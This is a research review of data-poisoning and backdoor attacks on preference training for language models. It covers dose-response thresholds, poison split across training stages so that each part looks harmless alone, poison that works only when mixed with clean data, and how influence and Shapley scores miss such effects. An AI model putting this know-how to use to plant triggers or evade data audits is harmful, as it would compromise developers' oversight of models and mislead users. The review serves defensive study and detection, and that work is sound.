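The smaller reward model agrees with the annotators on about 74% of ordinary test pairs. A trigger that reversed every ranking would reduce agreement to about 26%, so that is the practical floor. Measured against that floor, the first 212 or so poisoned pairs produce 65% of the possible effect on the smaller model, and twenty times as many produce 97%. Between doses of 5% and 10%, the elasticity of the effect with respect to dose is about 0.03, so the leave-one-out effects of some 4,250 poisoned pairs would add up to only a few per cent of their joint effect.

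Part of this plateau comes from measuring ranking accuracy, which doesn't change when an already flipped preference grows stronger. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward models became more confident in the harmful ranking as the dose rose.

The start of the curve is harder to judge because the experiments tested no dose between zero and 0.5%, so they would miss a threshold at 50 pairs. An attack limited to one harmful topic hints that the effect at low doses is almost proportional to the dose. Accuracy fell by 19 points at 0.5% poison and by 37 points at 1%, then also levelled off.

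The effect of dose also depends on what the poison is meant to teach. To make a model mention a chosen name in a chosen tone, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 poisoned pairs to a public dataset of about 44,000. The poisoned reward model ranked a response with the intended mention above the original preferred response 88% of the time, compared with 22% for a clean reward model. With half as much poison, the rate was still 86%. But when the reward model compared a mention in the chosen tone with one in the opposite tone, halving the poison cut the rate at which it favored the chosen tone from 92% to 58%, only slightly above the clean model's 50%.

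Measured from those clean baselines, the elasticity is about 0.04 for preferring the mention and 2.4 for getting the tone right. The same poisoned pairs were therefore redundant for the first target function and complementary for the second. Two doses are too few to draw a curve, and results varied a lot between the chosen names, but the difference between the two elasticities is large enough to take seriously.

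An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs to flip fewer of them. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can only flip labels, without adding a trigger, and tries to make the reward model rate target responses higher or lower than it should. In a safety test on a reward model built from LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded almost 100% of the time. In many of the paper's tests on robot control, video games and recommendations, similar success required flipping 1–10% of the labels. Because these figures come from different tasks, they don't show how the effect grows with dose.

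In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) confirm that the choice of which pairs to flip matters. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs and flipped the labels of a small, carefully chosen subset. Safety scores dropped substantially, while scores for ordinary chat hardly changed.

### Language models show little effect, then a large one

Rando and Tramèr next trained chat models against their poisoned reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this step. A clean reward model then scored the chat models' answers to 224 test prompts. The backdoor emerged at 5% poison and became stronger at 10%. Below 5%, one pass of training did not plant a general backdoor. The poisoned reward model's accuracy only fell from 30% to 28% between 4% and 5% poison, so its accuracy curve does not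 show where the backdoor emerges in the chat model.

A narrower backdoor, for prompts about murder, worked with 3% of the data poisoned. The general backdoor also worked at 3% when training ran for two passes instead of one, though it was weaker than at 5%. Model size made no clear difference.

DPO's curve also starts flat, even though DPO has no separate reward model. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) poisoned the same kind of data and trained three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Some of their attackers poison random pairs. Others use the full dataset and a cleanly trained copy of the model to select the pairs that should matter most. The table shows how much more harmful the trigger made the answers after five training passes through the data, as scored by a clean reward model.

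| Poisoned share | Llama 2, random pairs | Llama 2, selected pairs | Mistral, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 1.62 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 4.57 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 6.22 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | not given |

Randomly chosen poison had almost no effect at doses up to 1% but a large effect at 4%. The threshold could be anywhere between those doses (about 425 and 1,700 pairs), because the table has none in between. With selected pairs, the effect on Mistral follows a full S-shaped curve as the dose grows. The elasticity of the effect with respect to dose is about 1.5 between 0.5% and 1%, and 0.2 between 1% and 4%. Summed leave-one-out effects would therefore overstate the attack in the first range and understate it in the second.

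The well-known figure of 0.5% comes from the selected pairs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that DPO and PPO both need roughly 4–5% when the poison is random, so the 0.5% figure is not evidence that DPO is ten times easier to poison. The selection also depended on the model, since the best pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models.

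Picking pairs by an individual score made the group far more effective. This is somewhat encouraging for additive scores, because it means single scores carry information about joint effects. Forcing the selection to cover different subjects did not help (4.35 instead of 4.57 on Mistral at 1%), which suggests that redundancy among similar pairs did not limit the attack at that dose.

Attacks without a trigger were much harder in this setting. Even selected poison had to make up about 25% of the data to match the effect of 50% random poison. These attacks target ordinary prompts, so far more clean pairs contradict them than contradict an attack with a trigger.

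*On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* describes a milder goal, making answers longer when a question has a common opening word. The poisoned model wrote longer answers than a clean one for 70% of those questions and 54% of the others. Length is easy to change and not clearly harmful, so this result is weak evidence about the dose a safety backdoor needs.

### How a threshold arises between the two stages

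Ranking a harmful response above a harmless one is easier than making a language model write it. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that may almost never produce the harmful response, and the penalty for drifting from that model holds it back. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, and there are only two possible responses, then

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \frac{\text{reward margin}}{\beta}$$

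Here the log-odds and the margin are those of the harmful response over the harmless one, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.3$, the result depends heavily on where the language model starts:

| Reward margin for the harmful response | Harmful answers, starting from 0.1% | Harmful answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76% |
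| 2 | 44% | 99% |
| 3 | 96% | almost 100% |

A test of the reward model counts the attack as successful once the margin is above zero. The language model that starts from 0.1% needs a margin of about 2 before harmful answers become common. Between those margins, more poison strengthens a preference that is already wrong, but the reward model's accuracy has levelled off and the language model still rarely gives harmful answers.

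The log-odds in this formula are additive, so attributing them instead of the success rate would remove this threshold, as with datamodels.

Real training adds a second threshold that a change of scale does not remove. In reinforcement learning, the language model learns only from responses that it writes itself, so a reward for something it never writes has no effect. In a simple version with two responses and no penalty, the log-odds $\theta$ of the harmful one grow at the rate

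$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \propto \text{dose} \times \text{reward margin} \times q\,(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the current share of harmful answers to triggered prompts. The dose comes in because Rando and Tramèr's attacker also supplies the triggered prompts for this stage. Growth is slow while $q$ is small and speeds up as $q$ rises.

Suppose $q$ starts at 1% and a dose of 5% is just enough to bring it to 50% by the end of training. With the same reward margin, a dose of 4% brings it to only 6%, and 2.5% to only 2%. If $q$ starts at 10%, about an eighth of the original dose is enough. This is a simplified picture of PPO, but it shows how a backdoor can seem to appear suddenly between 4% and 5%. It also fits the experiment with two passes at 3%, which doubled the exposure to 6%. The reward model from the 3% dataset was less thoroughly poisoned, and the backdoor was weaker than with one pass at 5%.

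Baumgärtner and colleagues found the same dependence on both stages with a different training method. For each prompt, their language model generated 32 responses, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model was trained on the chosen responses. They did this three times. Favourable mentions of Coca-Cola rose from 8% of responses to 56%, 97% and almost 100% over the three rounds, while hostile mentions rose from 0.8% to only 11%. Each round multiplied the odds of a favourable mention by 15 to 30, and the odds of a hostile mention by 1.4 to 4.

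Across 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset, 18 attacks succeeded. With one exception, the hostile Coca-Cola attack, attacks succeeded only when the reward model ranked the wanted response above the original preferred one at least 83% of the time. The bar is this high because a wanted response has to beat the best of up to 31 others. Every attack succeeded when the language model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its responses before this stage. A clean reward model rarely picked such responses until they were in the majority, so Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

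DPO also shows a gap between what a model learns to prefer and what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the DPO pairs to make models express hostility to AI when the subject came up. The models learned the poisoned preference, but it carried over only partly to the text they wrote for new prompts. DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another, and both can remain less likely than many other things the model could write. The threshold therefore does not require a separate reward model, although having one makes it easier to see.

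### Poison in two datasets that fails in either one

By 2026 researchers had started to poison several stages of training at once. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same trigger into the examples that a model imitates before preference training, into the preference data, or into both. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests.

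Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the imitation data made the models comply with over 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training with either PPO or DPO then brought compliance back to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on its own with PPO. Combining the two kinds of poisoning produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but the smallest model resisted even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned.

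This attack is the clearest case of coordinated poisoning in the preference literature. Removing either set of poison ends the attack, so leave-one-out attributes the full effect to each set and counts it twice. Testing each dataset alone undercounts the effect, because each looks harmless without the other. A developer who scores only the preference pairs also leaves out the other poisoned dataset.

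The log-odds formula gives one explanation. Poisoned imitation data raises the starting rate of harmful answers, and a poisoned reward model stops preference training from lowering it again. A made-up example shows how each poison can fail on its own. If a clean model starts with log-odds of −8 and clean preference training subtracts another 8, the result is −16. If the first poison adds 10 and the second adds 12, the log-odds are −6 with only the first and −4 with only the second, or 0.2% and 1.8% harmful answers. With both, the log-odds are 6, or 99.8% harmful answers.

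These results seem to conflict with those of Rando and Tramèr, whose attack worked at a 5% poisoning rate. Their chat models had also been trained to imitate poisoned data before reinforcement learning, so they were already attacking two stages of training. However, they state that the attack also works when the imitation data is clean. Differences in the starting models may explain the rest of the conflict. Sanderson and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of refusals, which probably left very few harmful answers for PPO to reward.

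Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive under DPO, but they are not additive on the scale of attack success. On the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals produced 0% compliance after clean DPO, while poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs produced 93%. Splitting the same 1.5% total into 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs produced 100%. If poison has no effect alone but helps in combination, there is an interaction by definition. The effects may still be additive in log-odds.

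Two attackers with different triggers did not reinforce each other in this way. When a prompt contained both triggers, the trigger from the later stage determined the result. Clean DPO between imitation and PPO also suppressed the earlier backdoor, so a reward model trained on 5% poisoned data could not restore it.

### The same dose on many models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly with DPO. One attack poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to train the model to mention a brand or a political subject when a trigger was present. Averaged over four such targets, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

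Results also differed within a single model. After the same dose, Llama-2-7B mentioned one target 96 points more often and another only 4. A steep dose-response curve with a threshold that varies from case to case would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences in slope.

Fu and colleagues report a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect, and conclude that even a little poison can change behaviour dramatically. On the reading that fits this conclusion, each doubling of the dose adds about the same amount. The identical preference pairs in the earlier example behave almost like this, and such a curve means strong redundancy. (If the logarithm of the effect rose in a straight line instead, returns would accelerate and the sum would eventually be too large.)

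The main attacks compare as follows.

| Study | Attacker's access | Model and training | Poisoned share | Outcome | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Writes prompts and labels pairs | Reward models, 7 and 13 billion | 0.5% | Trigger reverses many rankings | Plateau |
| Rando and Tramèr | Same | Chat models, PPO | 5% | Harmful answers with trigger | Threshold |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds pairs to public data | 11 billion, best of 32 responses | 1–4.6% | Wanted mentions in 18 of 24 cases | Too few doses |
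| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Adds trigger, flips random labels | 7 billion, DPO | 4–5% | Harmful answers with trigger | Threshold |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Same, with pairs selected | 7 billion, DPO | 0.5% | Similar harm on Llama 2 | Early rise, then plateau |
| Wu and colleagues | Flips chosen labels | Reward model, 7 billion | 0.3% | Nearly 100% success | One dose cannot tell |
| Fu and colleagues | Modifies pairs, adds trigger | 22 models, mostly DPO | 3% | 0.7 to 82 points more mentions | Diminishing returns |
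| Sanderson and colleagues | Poisons two stages | Up to 8 billion, PPO | 2% of refusals and 5% of pairs | Backdoor only with both | Complementary stages |

### New attackers and the minimum dose

Recent work has also considered more kinds of attackers. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a training platform that finds the pairs on a chosen topic and flips their labels before training the reward model. If the flips happen on the platform, a developer could score every pair in the original dataset and find nothing wrong. Users can also poison the data through their feedback. Rando and Tramèr warned in 2023 that training automatically on feedback from a public chat interface would make curation harder, and Hillel and colleagues later studied an attack of this kind.

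Theorists have begun to study the smallest dose an attack needs to succeed. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse how many synthetic pairs an attacker needs to enforce a chosen behaviour under RLHF and under DPO. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* looks for the fewest label flips that bring a DPO model within a set distance of the attacker's target. Because that distance is fixed, an attack either succeeds or fails, and the minimum number of flips corresponds to the threshold $k$ in the earlier game.

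### A number of examples or a share of the data

Most of these studies state the dose as a percentage, but a percentage may be the wrong unit. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes during pre-training, when a language model first learns from a huge body of text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) describes their claim as saying that poisoning requires a near-constant number of samples rather than a fixed fraction.

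A constant number of poisoned pairs makes sense for a rare trigger. In the example with identical preference pairs, no clean pair involved the trigger, so adding more clean pairs would not have counteracted the poison. If preference training works the same way, a reward model trained on a million pairs is about as vulnerable to a few hundred false labels as one trained on 40,000. Clean pairs do contradict an attack on ordinary prompts, so the poisoned share of the dataset probably matters more there.

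The preference experiments don't settle whether the effect of poisoning depends more on the share of poisoned pairs or on their number. The two can't be separated within a single dataset, since 0.5% of 42,500 pairs is always about 212 pairs. Rando and Tramèr inferred that the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training, because two passes at 3% worked less well than one at 5%. But the second pass repeated only the reinforcement learning, and the reward model was still trained on data with just 3% poison. Baumgärtner and colleagues got similar final rankings from 2,000 poisoned pairs in one dataset (4.6%) and 3,500 in a much larger one (1%). This is only weak support for measuring the dose by the number of pairs, because the clean reward models differed so much between the datasets.

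Whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of them matters for datamodels, because small random subsets can break the first kind of attack but not the second. An experiment could separate the two cases by shrinking a preference dataset, first with the number of poisoned pairs held constant and then with their share held constant.

Halder and colleagues studied a different outcome, how much poison harms a model's performance on clean text. They trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and found that the damage grew roughly as $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $a$ is not a whole number. A power law has elasticity $a$ at every dose, so the summed leave-one-out effects would be about $a$ times the group effect.

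If training responds smoothly to poison, the exponent $a$ should be 2. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean model minimizes the clean loss, so the slope there is zero and the loss rises with $\varepsilon^2$. The parameter shifts from individual poisoned examples add up to the group's shift, but their leave-one-out effects on the loss add up to twice the group effect.

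To explain exponents that aren't whole numbers, Halder and colleagues solve a regression model in which rare examples carry much of the information and training cuts off extreme values. They derive an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and $2 - 2/q$ when data are plentiful, where $q$ describes how rare the extremes are. For $q = 4$ these are 0.67 and 1.5. With the same kind of poison, the sum of individual effects would therefore be a third below the true combined effect in the first case and 50% above it in the second.

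## Experiments in which poison works only alongside clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where poison needs clean data to work. Studies of dose usually assume that clean data either dilutes poison or has no effect on it. In these experiments, poisoned examples had little or no effect when models were fine-tuned on them alone, but poison of the same kind produced a clear backdoor when mixed with clean examples. Unlike in the attack on two training stages, where the attacker supplied both parts, one of the parts here is honest data.

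The language models in these experiments learned by imitating example answers, and an image classifier learned from labelled digits. None of the experiments used preference pairs, so the results apply to preference poisoning only by analogy.

### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request mentioned a user called Michael, the trigger name. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. The same model produced the clean examples by continuing lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

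They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B and asked it ten everyday questions, five times each, with and without the name Michael. After training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, it never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question included the name, and never when it didn't. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test.

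More data also means more training steps, which could have explained the rise. But training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%. Using 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones gave at most 4.0%. (The team did not repeat the check on training steps for the smaller mixtures.)

In experiments that fixed the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the rate of German answers rose from 0% with no poison to 58.7% at 30% poison, then fell back to 0% when every example was poisoned. The height of the peak is uncertain, since a second set of runs averaged only 36.7% at the same share. The 0% rate at full poisoning matters most for a defender, because a developer who trains a test model on a suspect batch alone would see no German answers.

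### Three other settings

The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour when the trigger is present.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Poison alone | Poison and clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-8B | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
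| Handwritten digits, small classifier | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, Michael asked for a bird in the 600 poisoned examples and got a now obsolete name from an 1838 book on American birds. In the 20,000 clean examples, other users got names from the same book that are still in use. The model then took on a 19th-century persona when Michael asked about unrelated subjects such as energy or immigration. A language model judged the answers leniently. When the researchers checked 220 of its positive verdicts on Gemma's answers by hand, they found a coherent persona in only 55.5%, so the true rates are probably well below the reported ones. The contrast with users of other names is still large, since the rate for them stayed at or below 6.1%.

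The reward-hacking experiment is the most relevant to safety, and it has the smallest effect. Its poisoned examples show a model gaming a task's stated scoring rule under a system prompt that asks for this. Developers use such prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, so that the model ties the bad behaviour to the request and behaves well otherwise. Here the prompt became the trigger for reward hacking. Every training set had 970 examples. The fully poisoned set reached a reward-hacking rate of 6.7%, while a mixture with only 194 poisoned examples reached 15.7%. Under an ordinary assistant prompt the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training. The figures come from each run's best epoch, which inflates them slightly, but a model trained only on clean examples reached just 5.4% under the same selection.

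For the digit classifier, the trigger was a white patch in one corner. The poison consisted of 500 patched digits from 0 to 4, all labelled 7, and every training set also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Clarke and colleagues measured how often the patch made the network classify those other digits as 7, although no poisoned example contained them. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this rate sixfold, even though the number of training steps was fixed and the network therefore saw each poisoned digit about 8 times instead of 38.

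On digits from 0 to 4, the poison worked without clean data, but the network also classified 83.5% of the unpatched digits in that range as 7. Adding clean examples corrected those errors, while patched digits were still misclassified. So the clean data that improves the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs also restricts the harmful behaviour to inputs with the trigger.

### What the effect depends on

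The trigger was essential in the number experiments. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in each, including those where it had exceeded 90%.

The effect also depended on how closely the clean data resembled the poison. In the reward-hacking experiment, the 15.7% came from clean answers to the same kind of task. Replacing those answers with general instructions gave 9.7%, coding instructions 8.8%, science and logic questions 7.6%, and mathematics problems 6.0%, which is no higher than with the poison alone. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions gave 0%. Replacing only half of them, which left some contrasting examples, weakened the effect without blocking it. The rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

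The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B. The model answered in German 18.0% of the time with 500 poisoned examples, 32.7% with 650, 70.0% with 1,500 and 72.0% with 5,000. The elasticity of this rate with respect to the number of poisoned examples, which equals the ratio of summed leave-one-out effects to the group effect, is about 2.3 between 500 and 650 examples and 0.02 between 1,500 and 5,000. At the full dose, the poisoned examples are therefore almost entirely redundant with one another, even though they depend on the clean data.

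The minimum was close to one poisoned example per batch, the small group of examples used for each training step. With 500 poisoned examples, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% alongside 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% alongside 200,000. Adding enough clean data can therefore weaken the poison.

The choice of optimiser also mattered. With AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, Gemma's best rates were between 88% and 98%. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they were 0% at three learning rates. In the bird experiment, SGD transmitted some of the persona, but equally for Michael and everyone else. Clarke and colleagues concede that the SGD runs may have trained too little. This looks more likely because Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that SGD can transmit a hidden preference through number lists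 if there is enough data. Their experiments had no trigger, so they don't show whether SGD can learn a preference that depends on one.

Poison can also work without clean data. Gemma learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone. A dataset of risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean examples, and adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. Clean data can even suppress a trait. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier subliminal-learning experiment by Simon Schrodi's team in which transmission almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model.

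### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Each training response has a score for how much of the trait it shows, averaging 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones. The regression predicts this score using a contribution $b_{\text{task}}$ from the task (continuing a list of numbers) and a contribution $b_{\text{trig}}$ from the trigger (the name Michael). Poisoned examples always contain both features, so the two contributions can't be separated using poisoned examples alone. Clean examples contain only the task.

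Leaving out noise, training minimises

$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\, b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are the penalty. Its strength is expressed as a number of imaginary examples without the trait: $a$ that contain only the task and $c$ that contain only the trigger. The key assumption is that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because a network represents a whole task more strongly than one name, so attributing the trait to the task needs a smaller change.

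At the minimum, the slopes in both directions are zero, which gives

$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}) = (a + q\,n_c)\, b_{\text{task}} = c\, b_{\text{trig}}$$

The unexplained part of the trait is therefore $c/n_p$ times $b_{\text{trig}}$, and $b_{\text{task}}$ is $c/(a + q n_c)$ times $b_{\text{trig}}$. These two parts and $b_{\text{trig}}$ itself must add up to 1. Writing $L$ for $b_{\text{trig}}$, the share of the trait attributed to the trigger,

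$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so $L$ is also the backdoor's strength on such a question.

The paper illustrates the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the denominator is $1 + 0.3 + 30$, so $L$ is 0.03. The task contribution is 0.96, so the model has learned almost the whole trait but attached it to the wrong feature. With 100,000 clean examples and $q = 1$, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and $L$ rises to 0.76. More clean data can't push $L$ above 0.77, because the term $c/n_p$ stays at 0.3. With 500 poisoned examples the ceiling is 0.25, which is how the formula accounts for the minimum dose.

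Measurements inside the network give the explanation some support. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's hidden states along the direction produced by an instruction to speak German. Training only on 100,000 poisoned examples moved them 100 units in that direction for Michael and 51 for other names, although the model answered neither in German. Training on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples moved them 600 units for Michael, while the movement for other names was almost at right angles to that direction. These results also suggest that a suspect batch could be better tested alone with a target function based on hidden states or log-probabilities, which could detect a shift that the rate of German answers misses. Such a test would still greatly understate the batch's effect in the mixture.

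The formula fits the overall shape of the results better than the details. If the clean prompts match the poisoned ones, it predicts a peak at 50% poison, but the German experiments peaked at 30% and 35%. A peak at 30% would require $q$ to be about 0.18, which seems low for prompts that differ mainly in the name. The formula also doesn't include batches, so it cannot explain why too much clean data weakens the effect of a small dose of poison. Finally, it predicts a stronger backdoor whenever both kinds of data increase. But in a version of the experiment with a misaligned teacher model, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples produced misaligned answers 70% of the time, while 150,000 of each produced them only 26% of the time.

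Transmission without a trigger is harder for the theory to explain. The regression assumes that everyday questions have nothing in common with the training task, so no trait could reach them without a trigger. Yet when Feng and colleagues trained Qwen on 25,800 number lists from a model told to love cats, with no trigger and no clean data, it named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. They used the smallest possible LoRA adapter, an add-on that restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights. With full fine-tuning, the rate was only 3%. Whether poison looks harmless alone can therefore depend on a routine training setting.

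### How different scores divide the blame

Clarke and colleagues did not compute attribution scores, but we can use their formula to calculate what the scores would be. The following numbers are new calculations, not experimental results. They use the constants above and take the strength of the backdoor, $L$, as the target function.

| Measure | 5,000 poisoned examples | 100,000 clean examples |
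|---|---|---|
| Train on the block alone | 0.03 | 0 |
| Sum of influence scores in the mixture | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| Shapley value, two blocks as players | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value, every example a player | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Remove the block from the mixture and retrain | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Testing the poisoned block alone finds 4% of the effect it has when mixed with clean data. The shortfall comes from leaving out the clean data rather than from additive scoring, since this test doesn't add any scores together.

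An influence score is the slope of $L$ as one example gains or loses weight. For a poisoned example it is $L^2 c/n_p^2$, or 0.000035. For a clean example it is $L^2 c\,q/(a + q n_c)^2$, or 0.000000087. Each poisoned example scores about 400 times as high as each clean one, so the scores rank the two groups correctly. But the 5,000 poisoned scores add up to only 0.17, less than a quarter of the true group effect of 0.76, because the other 4,999 poisoned examples mask the effect of each one.

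The ranking is right only because poisoned examples are the minority. With $q = 1$, the ratio of a poisoned example's score to a clean one's is roughly $(n_c/n_p)^2$, so the scarcer kind scores higher. If the 5,000 poisoned examples came with only 1,000 clean ones, each clean example would score about 23 times as high as a poisoned one. When an attacker controls a small share of a preference dataset, the poisoned examples would normally score higher, but a developer who fine-tunes on a small, heavily poisoned collection could find clean examples at the top of the list.

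Datamodels have a related weakness. Random subsets keep about the same proportions of poisoned and clean examples, so almost no model is trained on the poison without the clean data it needs. The attribution scores for the poisoned block sum to about 0.45 when each model trains on half the data and 1.7 when each trains on a tenth.

For two blocks, the Shapley value averages over two orders. The poison adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.76 if it comes second, for an average of 0.40. The clean data adds nothing if it comes first and 0.73 if it comes second, for an average of 0.36. The total is correct, but the clean data gets almost as much blame as the poison. Deleting the clean block on that basis would be a mistake, because it would end the backdoor on everyday questions but leave the poison in place, with the trait now attached to the task. In the digit experiment, the network trained without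 the clean data classified most ordinary digits from 0 to 4 as 7s.

The split is nearly even because there are only two blocks. When every example is a separate player, a few thousand clean examples usually come early in the ordering and provide enough contrast, so the rest add almost nothing. The poison then receives 0.72 of the 0.76. A developer could get nearly the same result with 21 players instead of 105,000. If the clean data came from 20 suppliers of equal size and the poison from one more, the poisoning supplier's Shapley value would be 0.71 and each honest supplier's about 0.003. So it still makes sense to group examples by annotator or supplier, but not to put all the trusted-looking data in one group.

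The best and simplest test for a single suspect batch is to remove it from the full dataset and retrain. This gives the correct value of 0.76, while training on the batch alone gives 0.03. Each test takes one extra training run, or a few to average out noise. The removal test still needs evaluation prompts that contain the trigger, which a developer may not have.

### Could clean preference pairs do the same?

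In its summary, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) limits the finding to "small models fine-tuned on datasets we constructed". Most of the experiments used the same trigger name, and nearly all the language models were trained with LoRA adapters. The team did not test full fine-tuning of larger models.

Preference data can at least carry hidden traits. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that labels transmitted a liking for particular animals and that, for cats and lions, DPO had the strongest effect of the methods tested. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected 25,000 pairs from a public collection of 740,000 that had a faint statistical association with flattery or misalignment. The pairs looked unrelated to either trait, but compared with DPO on random pairs, DPO on them strengthened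 the intended trait in every model tested. Feng and colleagues found that, contrary to what a developer might expect, this kind of transfer grew when a stronger DPO penalty held the model closer to its starting point, and disappeared when the penalty was weak.

These experiments support only part of the analogy. They show that pairs which look harmless individually can change a model together, but Feng and colleagues added more biased data, not clean contrasting data. Clarke and colleagues knew of no earlier subliminal-learning study in which adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples increased transmission.

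Existing attacks on reward models don't settle the matter either. Rando and Tramèr varied the poisoned share from 0.5% to 10%, so clean pairs outnumbered poisoned ones by at least nine to one. If clean pairs supply the contrast that ties harmful preferences to the trigger, all of their poisoned models were trained with plenty of that contrast. A reward model trained only on the mislabelled pairs would probably learn to prefer harmful responses with or without the trigger, much as the digit classifier did on the kinds of digit it had seen poisoned.

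A direct test would keep a few thousand poisoned pairs fixed, add clean pairs in steps from zero, and measure the reward margin with and without the trigger. It should include topics absent from the poisoned pairs, because the digit classifier needed clean data only for digits the attacker had never touched.

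## Tests of influence scores on manipulated preference labels

Min and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether an additive score can find false preference labels. They flipped labels in real preference data to favour long or flattering answers, trained a reward model and ranked every pair by its influence score. The ranking identified flipped pairs much better than chance, but a list long enough to catch most of them contained many more unaltered pairs than flipped ones, and the method depended on knowing which fault to look for. No published experiment appears to have run this test on pairs that do harm only in combination.

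### Flipped labels in a reward model

Both experiments used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset. For length bias, the team took a fifth of the pairs and switched the label to the longer response wherever the shorter one had been preferred, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy bias, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each response from 1 to 5 for how much it flattered or agreed with the user. The team then flipped labels towards the more sycophantic response where the two responses' ratings differed by less than 1.5. This changed 4.17% of the labels, and the flips were fairly subtle because the rating gaps were small.

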